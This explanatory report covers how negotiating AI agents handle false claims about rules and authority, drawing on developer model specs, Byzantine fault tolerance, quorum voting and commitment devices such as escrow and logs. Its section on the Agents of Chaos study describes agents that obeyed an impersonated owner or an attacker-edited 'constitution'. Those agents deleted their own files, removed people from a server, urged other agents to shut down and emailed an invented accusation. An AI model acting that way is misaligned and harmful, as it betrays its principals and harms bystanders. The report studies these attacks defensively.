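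Bargaining agents could use a similar check. Before a sale became final, each agent could send the platform its own account of the limit, the round number and the bids, and the platform could stop the sale if either account differed from its records. TLS protects two parties against someone who alters messages between them, but in bargaining the seller itself might lie about the limit. If the buyer believed the lie, the two agents' accounts would match, so the platform would need to compare them with its own records.

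### What developers tell their models

The companies that train models also have to decide whose instructions those models should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. An agent that negotiates for somebody else isn't a principal, and Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions. Claude should also treat instructions it finds in documents, search results and tool outputs as information.

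These roles depend on an entity's place in the conversation, so they apply between copies of Claude too. When one copy directs several others, it acts as their principal, but it should treat the reports they send back as information.

Anthropic leaves Claude to judge how far to rely on information that may be false. It gives more definite guidance on claims to authority. Unless it has evidence otherwise, Claude should presume that Anthropic is not taking part in the conversation, and it should doubt anyone who claims without proof to be writing for the company. If a user's message includes text attributed to the operator, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user.

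Anthropic wants Claude to be less wary of unverified text that claims to come from the operator when that text asks for more caution. In its example, the operator has allowed Claude to curse, but text in the user's message that claims to be from the operator tells it not to. Claude can simply comply, because it would stop cursing if the user asked.

That reason is a better guide for negotiating agents than a general preference for tighter limits. The van seller's claim also tightens a limit, but believing it could cost the buyer money. The buyer's agent should ask whether it would do what the claim calls for if the seller openly requested it. It wouldn't make its best offer just because the seller wanted one, so it needs better evidence than the seller's word.

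Anthropic expects the constitution to change "in important ways" but doesn't appear to have revised it since January. The web version, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude’s Constitution*, carried no notice of a revision in late November 2026.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a chain of command. In the April 2025 version, each instruction has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the first version, from 2024, which required models to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs were untrusted and to treat any instructions in them as information. The 2025 versions also let a developer or user explicitly delegate authority to such text.

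OpenAI published a substantial revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. It also added that the model shouldn't get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to make a payment shouldn't ask another agent to make it.

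Anthropic instead lets an operator give users more trust than they would normally have, but never more than the operator itself has. Under both companies' documents, the seller's agent has no authority over the buyer's agent unless someone with that authority grants it.

Models don't always behave as these documents prescribe. OpenAI cautions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by the German AI news site KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

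### Deployed agents and false authority

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which agents accepted authority that nobody had granted. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and each had a human owner. They had email accounts, a shared chat service and the ability to run commands on their own machines.

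In one test, a researcher changed their display name in the chat service to match that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent accepted the name without checking the account number. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

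In another test, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit, and later followed rules the researcher had added by removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to a second agent without being asked. In Hart's terms, the agent had a rule of recognition, since it treated whatever the document contained as a rule, but it had no rule of change restricting who could amend the document.

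The agents resisted some cruder attempts. One refused to circulate a fake system update and dismissed official-looking override tags, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and didn't record every failed attempt, so their cases can't show how often agents make these mistakes. They do show that an agent can reject a message made to look like a system command and still obey a stranger who uses a familiar name.

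### When the emergency is real

The worst of these failures would not have happened if the agents had kept the old rule until an authorised channel changed it. This policy is hardest to defend in a real emergency that only a peer has reported.

Suppose several companies' robots share a warehouse, and the operator's rules allow them to use every aisle. One company's agent tells another that the operator has closed aisle 7 because of a chemical leak, and that the notice system is down. The second agent can't reach the operator. If it applies the presumption, it will treat the aisle as open, and its robots may drive into the leak.

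But the presumption only settles what the rule is. The old rule permits robots to use aisle 7 but doesn't require it, so the agent can treat the aisle as officially open and still send its robots another way. If a detour costs $200 and driving into a leak would cost $50,000, the agent should act on the warning when the chance of a leak is above 200/50,200, or about 0.4%, so even a warning from a peer with a poor record should be enough to cause a detour.

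A competitor could abuse this by reporting a new leak every hour. The agent can limit the damage by ending the detour after a set time unless someone confirms the leak, and by telling the operator afterwards who raised the alarm. After a peer has raised several false alarms, the probability that its next report is true may fall below even a 0.4% threshold.

Suppose the peer adds that the emergency rules require all robots to carry their stock to the peer's own loading bay. If this is false and the agent complies, it could lose $50,000 of its principal's goods. If it's true and the agent does nothing, the leak might ruin the same goods. Because the possible losses are equal, complying would reduce the expected loss only if the claim were more than 50% likely to be true. However likely it is, the agent has no authority to hand the goods over. It should wait for the operator and accept that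 it will occasionally lose goods it could have saved.

In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and described an urgent threat from a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. The threat was invented, so waiting would have done no harm, but the agent couldn't take the emails back.

The presumption is hardest to maintain when the old rule requires the dangerous act, for example if a contract requires the robots to deliver through aisle 7 by noon. The agent must then either break the rule or take the risk. The operator can avoid this by adopting a rule of change for emergencies in advance. The rule might let any participant close an aisle for thirty minutes, log every closure and charge for false alarms. Railways similarly let any passenger pull an emergency handle to stop the train, but not to start it, and penalize misuse.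 Anthropic reasons similarly about requests to pause. Because stopping is rarely harmful, Claude should comply when such a request genuinely comes from Anthropic, even if Claude disagrees.

The authorised channel can also be compromised in an emergency. Shapira and colleagues had a researcher email two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his chat and email accounts. Both agents reasonably refused to cooperate, but then confirmed their owner's identity by asking the chat account that the email said was stolen, where an impostor would have given the same answer as the real owner.

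The agents also rejected every other proof the researcher offered. One objected that accepting them would let the sender decide "what counts as proof". That was a fair objection, but Shapira and colleagues point out that rejecting every proof would have left an owner who really was locked out with no way to regain the agents' trust. An owner can prevent this by registering a second channel beforehand, such as a phone number, a colleague who can vouch for them or a key for signing messages. The agents could then have put off anything irreversible until they had checked through that channel.

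## What does Byzantine fault tolerance offer when some agents lie?

When several agents share the same rules, an agent that hears a doubtful claim can ask the others what they heard. This helps only if the agents can combine their answers without letting a liar among them exploit the process. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980 under the name Byzantine fault tolerance. They call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including equivocating, which means telling different parties different things about the same matter.

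### The generals and their two conditions

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined a commander who sends an order, either "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants camped around a city. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander. The loyal ones need a procedure that guarantees two things:

- **Agreement:** all loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
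- **Validity:** if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order the commander sent.

Either condition would be easy to meet alone, but guaranteeing both is difficult. The lieutenants could achieve validity by obeying whatever order they received, or agreement by always retreating.

In the coordinated attack problem, the generals were honest but their messengers might not arrive. In the Byzantine generals problem, every message arrives, and the recipient knows who sent it and can notice when nothing comes, but the sender may lie. The practical concern was computer hardware, since a faulty sensor can give different readings to different processors. Lamport later explained that he presented the problem as a story because problems with stories get more attention.

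### Why three generals can't cope with one traitor

Suppose there are two lieutenants, Irene and Leo. The commander orders Irene to attack, but Leo tells her he was ordered to retreat. If Leo is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Irene must attack to satisfy validity. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent them different orders. Irene receives the same messages in both cases, so she has to attack in both.

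Now suppose the commander did send different orders. Leo was told to retreat, and Irene tells him she was told to attack. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Irene is lying, so by the same reasoning he has to retreat. Irene attacks, Leo retreats, and they fail to agree. More conversation doesn't help, because a traitorous lieutenant can answer every question just as a loyal one would.

The result extends to larger groups. If a procedure let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the procedure can handle, so the three could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, no such procedure for six exists.

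In general, n agents can tolerate f liars only if n is at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one liar takes at least four agents, two liars at least seven, and three at least ten. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same bound applies even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Four agents and a disputed limit

Four agents are enough to tolerate one liar. Suppose agents A, B, C and D are dividing up delivery slots for four companies, with a limit of six rounds. The platform sends its notices only to A, which passes them on. A now reports that the limit is four rounds.

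A sends its report to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what A said. Each then has three versions, one directly from A and two relayed, and adopts the majority version.

| Who lies | B hears from A, C, D | C hears from A, B, D | D hears from A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, who tells B and C that A said "six" | four, four, six | four, four, six | four, four, four |
| A, who says "four" to B and C but "six" to D | four, four, six | four, four, six | six, four, four |

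In both cases, every honest recipient settles on four. B receives the same messages in both, so it can't tell whether A or D is lying, but it doesn't need to know. If A sends nothing, the recipients need a default, and keeping the old limit of six is the obvious one.

The procedure requires many more messages as the number of possible liars grows. Four agents guarding against one liar exchange nine messages. Seven agents guarding against two liars also have to pass on the relayed messages they receive, for a total of 156 messages.

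If each agent has its own information about the limit, the group can run the procedure four times, once with each agent as the sender. All honest agents then hold the same list of four reports and can take the majority. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can change such a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and argue that neither plan could then be called bad. That is reasonable for a battle plan, but a round limit has a correct value, so a liar who changes the result of a close vote can make all the honest agents adopt the wrong limit.

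Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a weakness of this kind in their own protocol for committees of language-model agents. In their example, the honest agents vote five to three that the evidence for a claim is insufficient, and two liars vote that the evidence supports it. The vote is then tied at five each, which the protocol's published tie-break resolved as "support". Liars who had read the specification could therefore get the honest minority's verdict certified. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a margin of at least one vote. In a vote on changing a rule, a tie should likewise leave the old rule in place.

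### What signatures add

The three-general argument works only if a lieutenant can misreport the order he received. If the commander signs every order and nobody can forge his signature, Leo has to show Irene the order itself.

Suppose A sends B a signed "four" and C a signed "six". When B and C exchange copies, both see that A signed contradictory statements, and both can fall back on the old limit. If A is honest and signs "four" for both, C can't produce a "six" signed by A, so B follows A. Three agents can therefore cope with one liar. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures allow a group of any size to cope with any number of traitors, as long as messages arrive within a known time.

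The contradictory copies are also evidence that outsiders can check. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) applies this to agents that pass tasks along a chain. An auditor can ask every participant for its messages and look for two signed versions of the same step. But both versions have to reach someone honest. A seller's agent could sign "four" for one buyer and "six" for another, and neither buyer would notice the contradiction unless they compared the messages.

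A signature also stays valid when someone resends an old message. The platform should therefore state in each notice which negotiation it applies to, or a liar could reuse a genuine notice from last week.

A signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true, so a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie" (Ghosh, 2026, *PCM*). Ghosh proposes attaching records from a log that the agent can't write to, and treating anything that rests only on the agent's word as unproven. In a test with 712 lies, a receiver using this method accepted ten, while models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. All ten cited a real event that a later one had made out of date, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. An agent could similarly cite a real announcement of a cut to the round limit that the platform had since withdrawn.

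### Why any two quorums share an honest agent

Signatures don't remove the one-third bound on liars when nobody knows how long a message may take. Suppose the four delivery agents can change the limit themselves by a signed vote. They can't require all four signatures, because a liar could block every change by staying silent, and the others couldn't tell its silence from a slow connection. So they require three. A group large enough to decide is called a quorum.

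If one of four agents is a liar and a quorum is three, the liar can't get one quorum to sign for four rounds and another to sign for six. Any two quorums share at least two members, so at least one honest agent would have to sign both, which honest agents don't do. With three agents, a quorum could have no more than two members, and two quorums might share only the liar.

A larger group of 3f + 1 agents, of which up to f may lie, uses quorums of 2f + 1. Any two quorums share at least f + 1 agents, so at least one of the shared agents is honest. An agent that was offline during the vote can check the signatures afterwards without trusting whoever forwards them.

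### Where a vote doesn't help

The van sale has only two parties. Lamport and colleagues call the two-general case trivial, because a single lieutenant has nobody to disagree with and satisfies both conditions by obeying the commander. The buyer's agent would likewise satisfy both conditions by accepting whatever the seller said.

Other agents are useful as witnesses only if they have their own information about the limit and are independent of the seller. Otherwise the seller could supply enough friendly witnesses to win the vote. If the platform joins the conversation, the buyer's agent can ask it instead.

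Even in a larger group, agreement on a value doesn't make it true. If A lied in the delivery example and the platform's limit was still six, the procedure worked as designed, but B, C and D agreed on four, which is wrong. Lamport and colleagues accepted this limitation. Their method ensures only that every processor uses the same radar reading, even if that reading is wrong, so they recommended several radars for important readings.

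*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that needs disk space, misreads a folder name, and proposes deleting a database's only usable backups. A consensus protocol would faithfully carry out the deletion on every machine.

The exception is a rule the agents have the power to set. If the platform lets the four delivery agents set their own limit with three votes, a valid vote for four rounds makes that the limit. Hart would call this voting procedure a rule of change. Consensus protocols are therefore useful for making rules and keeping everyone's copy the same, but they are a poor way to find out what somebody else has decided.

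### Copies that fail together

The 3f + 1 bound assumes that at most f agents will fail. If four agents run on the same model, a forged notice that fools one will probably fool the others, so f could be four. He and Yu argue that it is unsafe to assume independent failures when agents share a model family, because they may share weaknesses from training.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra voters. If any two of n voters have errors with correlation γ, their vote is only as steady as that of this many independent voters:

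n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.5, four agents are worth 1.6 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand are worth about ten.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using them may not solve the problem.

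*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that even the best method of choosing among the answers cannot succeed on questions that every model gets wrong.

A deliberately varied panel may still do much better than a single agent. In He and Yu's test on simulated changes to computer infrastructure, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while a panel of validators with different roles and from different model families approved 0.3%. Some panel members also had a veto, and the system gave more weight to validators with better records, so diversity may not explain the whole improvement.

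A group that votes on rule claims should therefore count independent sources rather than agents. Four agents that all read the same hacked rules page have one source between them, even if each runs on a different model.

### Can language models reach agreement?

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents an easy version of the problem. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on any one of those numbers. The game ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models.

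In 600 runs without any liars, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, in which the group never reached a decision. The larger model's success rate was 75.4% when the instructions didn't mention that liars might be present and 59.1% when they did.

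Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents running on the larger model. The success rate collapsed with even one liar, mostly because the groups reached no decision. They rarely stopped on an invalid result. The liars did this without equivocating, since the rules made them send everyone the same message. In a vote on a rule change, failing to decide does limited harm if the old rule stays in force and is safe to follow.

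These failures don't contradict the theory, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but not that agents will find it by talking. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested this with a similar game on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, using fifteen honest agents and a growing number of liars. Some liars pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. The honest agents often failed to agree even when liars made up less than a third of the group.

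The researchers then used ordinary code to filter the proposals before the honest agents saw them. To allow for f liars, the filter removed the f highest and f lowest numbers, so every remaining number fell within the range of the honest proposals. Agreement rose to about 100%.

The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of liars. When it was set for six liars but there were really none, two or four, the agents reached agreement in every trial, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of trials without it. There were only ten trials of each kind, but the differences are large.

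Both experiments used weak models, and the best current ones might do better. Even so, designers have little reason to leave the counting to a language model when a few lines of code can do it reliably.

The filter kept working even when there were more liars than the one-third bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their liars always proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and that a subtler liar could propose numbers within the honest range. The bound concerns the worst possible liar, so success against an unsophisticated one doesn't refute it.

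### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported much greater success in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They connected seven agents in various network shapes and made up to six of them malicious. With six malicious agents, the group still correctly answered 70% to 90% of mathematics questions, depending on the network, and 10% to 90% of questions that tested safety judgement.

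The researchers then had each agent adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident, and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence. When the researchers estimated confidence from a model's internal activity, the group answered every question correctly in every network. When the agents stated their own confidence, the group got 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

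This result is weak evidence against the one-third bound because the "malicious" agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. They were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used only ten questions of each type, and picked ones that strong models tended to get right and weak models wrong. With six malicious agents out of seven, only one honest agent is left, and Lamport and colleagues call that case vacuous because the agent has nobody to agree with.

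Whether an agent can check an answer itself matters even more. An agent that can solve a mathematics problem can check six wrong answers and reject them all, so it doesn't need a majority. The one-third bound applies when honest agents can't check a message except by asking one another. B can't work out by reasoning what notice the platform sent to A, and many other claims about rules can't be checked that way either.

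### Scoring answers instead of counting them

Zheng and colleagues' method also depends on agents reporting their confidence honestly. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with four strong agents, two weak ones and a liar that sent poor answers while claiming complete confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, the majority answer was right only 35% to 43% of the time.

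In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent ignores the sender's stated confidence and scores every answer itself. It discards up to F of the answers it scores below its own, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it might have. It then revises its answer using the rest, and the agents repeat this for six rounds. On the same problems, the majority answer was right 79% to 80% of the time.

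The researchers also tested four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol alongside three liars. The honest agents began with every answer right, but their accuracy fell to 10% with confidence weighting and to 93% when they scored the answers themselves.

The design also requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. If every agent then discards F neighbours, that member still has an outside connection, so the network can't split into groups whose members hear only from each other.

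All this assumes that each agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, that every question has an objectively correct answer, and that the agents are good at recognising it. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question independently and separate evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores move that point much less than they would move an average.

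On 100 difficult questions, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times. Simulated systems in which agents voted on one leader's proposal did so 64 times when they required two-thirds of the votes and 50 times when they required a simple majority. In a separate test on one question with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer when there were six dishonest evaluators, but chose the liar's answer when there were seven.

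DecentLLMs can tolerate almost half its evaluators being dishonest because it makes stronger assumptions. Its agents have signing keys, messages arrive within a known time, and a broadcast procedure gives every evaluator the same set of scores. It also needs honest evaluators to judge well, but in the one-question test they scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

Neither system would have helped B, C and D much. "The limit is four rounds" and "the limit is six rounds" are equally plausible, so agents that scored them on their content would be guessing. An evaluator with access to the platform's rules could score them accurately, but it would do better to send the other agents a copy of the rules signed by the platform.

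## Can commitment devices make trust unnecessary?

A signed copy of the platform's rules would settle the dispute over the round limit, but bargaining agents also make claims about hidden bids, payments and what their principals have authorised. Commitment devices, which make breaking one's word impossible, costly or visible, can help with many of these claims. An agent that relies on them still needs trust, but it can trust a platform, a bank or a piece of software instead of a counterparty that gains from being believed.

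| Device | A claim it covers | Whom the agents must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared append-only log | "The limit is four rounds, and this is round three" | Whoever writes the entries and keeps the log online |
| Commit-and-reveal | "I chose my price before I saw yours" | Whoever enforces the deadline for revealing |
| Escrow | "I have the money and will pay on delivery" | The escrow holder, and whoever reports the delivery |
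| Forfeitable deposit | Any claim that someone could later prove false | Whoever holds the deposit and judges the proof |
| Signed authorisation | "My principal lets me spend this much" | Whoever protects the principal's signing key |
| Neutral referee | "That move is within the rules" | The referee |

### Logs, sealed prices, escrow and referees

Participants can add to an append-only log but can't edit it. The usual design uses a hash function to turn each entry into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can find two texts that have the same fingerprint. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to alter all the later ones too. This changes the latest fingerprint, so an agent that saved the original will notice.

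If the van platform kept the round limit and every bid in such a log, the buyer's agent could check the seller's claim by reading one entry. The platform could still write a wrong limit or show each side a different log, but the agents could detect differing logs by comparing fingerprints. Logs can also record plans. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a protocol called MPAC, which requires agents with different principals to declare what they intend to do before they act on shared data.

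Commit-and-reveal is for moves that must stay hidden until both sides have chosen. Suppose the platform asks both sides for one final price, and each agent worries that the other will wait to see its number. Each agent first publishes the fingerprint of its price, and reveals the price only when both fingerprints are in. If an agent then reveals a different price, it won't match the fingerprint. A van has only a few thousand plausible prices, so an opponent could compute the fingerprint of each one and find the match. To prevent this, each agent adds a long random number to its price before computing the fingerprint, and later reveals both together.

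A matching fingerprint proves that the price hasn't changed since the agent committed to it, but not that a seller's "lowest price" was its lowest. An agent can also refuse to reveal a price that has turned out badly for it, so the platform needs to penalize agents that don't reveal their prices.

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the van arrives. The seller no longer has to believe that the buyer can pay, and the buyer doesn't have to pay the seller before getting the van.

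A mediator can go further and carry out the deal itself. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which either side can hand a trade to a mediator. If both do, the mediator executes the trade and neither can cheat. If only one does, the other can still cheat unless the mediator cancels the trade, but agents may find a mediator that does this less useful.

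### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the seller's agent would gain $15 by lying about the limit, which is what the buyer loses by making its best offer too early. The platform holds a deposit from the seller and keeps it if anyone proves the lie. If the chance of proof is 25%, the seller loses a quarter of the deposit on average, so lying stops paying when the deposit exceeds $60. In general:

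deposit > gain from the lie / chance of proof

This assumes that a liar keeps the $15 even when the platform catches it. If the platform also reversed the sale, the liar would gain $15 only 75% of the time, and a deposit above $45 would be enough. Mistakes by the platform would raise the required deposit. If liars kept the $15 and the platform wrongly took the deposits of 2% of honest sellers, the deposit would have to exceed about $65, and honest sellers would lose $1.30 each on average.

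The chance of proof depends on the kind of claim. The platform knows its own limit, so whenever it checks a message that misstates the limit, it can prove the claim is false. If it checked every message, a deposit just above $15 would be enough. A seller's true lowest price is much harder to prove. With a 1% chance of proof, the deposit would have to exceed $1,500, and with no chance of proof, no deposit would work.

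*SoK*, a survey of systems for commerce between agents by Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), derives a similar rule for evaluators who approve work before a client pays. If a payment needs several approvals, a cheat has to bribe several evaluators, so each evaluator can post a smaller deposit. If cheating gains $15, a wrong approval has a 25% chance of being proved, and payment needs three approvals, each deposit has to exceed $20. The survey warns that nobody may be able to prove that an approval of subjective work was wrong, and that raising the deposit doesn't solve this.

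A deposit also changes how the hearer should treat the claim. In the earlier example, the buyer's agent should ignore the seller's message if 30% of sellers lie when there has been no cut, and act on it if 10% do. A deposit that reduced lying from 30% to 10% would make the message worth acting on.

### Reputation as a deposit of future business

A seller with a good reputation can put future business at stake instead of cash. Suppose that being trusted is worth $2 on each later sale, and that after every sale there is a 90% chance of another. The seller's reputation is then worth $18 (2 × 0.9/0.1), so it shouldn't lie to gain $15 if exposure is certain. If the chance of another sale were 85%, its reputation would be worth about $11 and the lie would be profitable. If the chance of exposure were only 25%, the seller's reputation would have to be worth more than $60 to deter the same lie.

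A seller's reputation doesn't protect buyers in a sale that the seller knows is its last. If buyers also know it is the last, they will distrust the seller whatever its record. The seller then gains nothing by being honest in the second-to-last sale, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first. This doesn't happen when the seller and buyers are uncertain which sale will be the last.

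Disposable identities cause a similar problem, because an agent can lie, abandon its name and register a new one. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent with a new identity may have little to lose even when a large payment is at stake. A platform can ask newcomers for a deposit, or tie each agent to a principal whose identity the platform has checked.

Public records of reputation are still poor evidence. Sun and colleagues examined the first 10,000 identities registered on Ethereum under ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on a blockchain, and found 980 feedback records. Of the 219 supporting documents they could read, only two contained a structured reference to a payment, and none identified a task in the fields the researchers searched. A buyer's agent could see that someone had praised a seller, but could rarely connect the praise to a real job.

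In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other devices. They had language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. A score of 0% means the players earned what they would if everyone were selfish, and 100% what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average score |
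|---|---|
| No device | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, showing only the partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on each player's actions | 80% |

Each round of the repeated games had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so the models never knew which would be the last. Reputation can in theory sustain full cooperation under these conditions, but the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a good record did little to earn cooperation.

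These games measured cooperation rather than honesty. The contracts also had an advantage that real ones often lack, since the game software had a complete and accurate record of what each player had done.

### Agents that read each other's code

An agent could make its promise credible by showing the program that will carry it out. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who must each decide whether to share disk space. Both gain if both share, but each does best by using the other's space without sharing. Each can submit a program that reads the other's and shares if the two programs are identical, but otherwise doesn't.

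If both programmers submit this program, both share. A programmer who submits anything else gets no access to the other's space and does worse. Because neither can gain by switching, the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others were trying to hurt it.

People make conditional commitments without computers too. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise an item for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. The paper's solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of on the resulting action. If each shop promises to undercut the other's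 *advertised* price, both sell at $450.

They also describe a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer who cooperates with lawyers of the same type and fights everyone else. Hiring such a lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, so both can hire one and settle peacefully. This works only if the lawyers know each other's type.

Bargaining agents could apply the idea to rule claims by each running a small program that forwards the platform's notices unaltered. They would deal only with agents that run the same program and ignore rule claims that arrive any other way.

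Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because renaming a variable makes two programs differ even if they behave the same way. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes attempts to do better. Programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate have worked only in a specially built language. In a 2013 tournament where ordinary programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

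A program can instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains how to prevent this by having each program, a small fraction of the time, cooperate without simulating anything. If each does so 5% of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty programs on average.

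Commitment devices don't transfer easily to language models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them whether it will keep a promise. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, but not how that model will respond to the next message.

One way around this is to have the models write programs that act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for a repeated game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. Current models may do better, but they may also be better at writing deceptive code. Some agents in the study wrote misleading programs when the researchers told them to deceive. Even perfect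 understanding of the code may not make the results predictable. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) reports that single games between fully transparent programs still have counterintuitive outcomes.

Glass replaced code with plain language. Players wrote down when they would share a sum of money, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' policies and applied them. Of the nine policies in the first tournament, sharing only with those who would share in return did best, and never sharing did worst. But because Claude applied the policies, no player could depart from what it had written. Elsewhere, a reader can't check that an agent will follow its written policy unless software forces it to.

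Designers can get part of the benefit by putting a short, readable program in charge of an agent's important actions. For example, the program might release a payment only when it receives a signed delivery record. The model could still write anything, but the counterparty would need to understand only the program to know when it would get paid.

### What today's protocols check

Many agents now communicate through two protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange messages and delegate tasks. Neither protocol makes the other party's claims reliable. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), A2A hides each agent's internal logic from the others and doesn't define how they should negotiate, while MCP doesn't require anyone to sign the policies it carries.

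*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding bargaining and auction rules to A2A. Every offer must state its turn number and the deadline, and nobody can change the deadline after the task begins. Software between the agents checks each message, returns any that breaks a rule and keeps a log. Sealed bids use commit-and-reveal.

If the van seller entered "four" as the deadline in a six-round negotiation, this software would reject the message. It checks only specified fields, so it wouldn't catch the same claim in ordinary prose. The buyer's agent would be safe if it took the limit from the deadline field and ignored anything the seller wrote about it in prose. Both sides would still have to trust whoever ran the software. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't test false rule claims, so their experiments show only how the system affects ordinary bargaining.

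The experiments used 30 trials per condition with each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. In the first task, two agents divided two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. The best division gave each agent all of its preferred good, and splitting both goods evenly achieved 75% of that division's total value.

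| Model and condition | Reached a deal | Average value of deals, as a share of the best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, structured messages | 100% | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, structured and checked | 100% | 78% | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93% | 76% | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured messages | 100% | 84% | 7 points |
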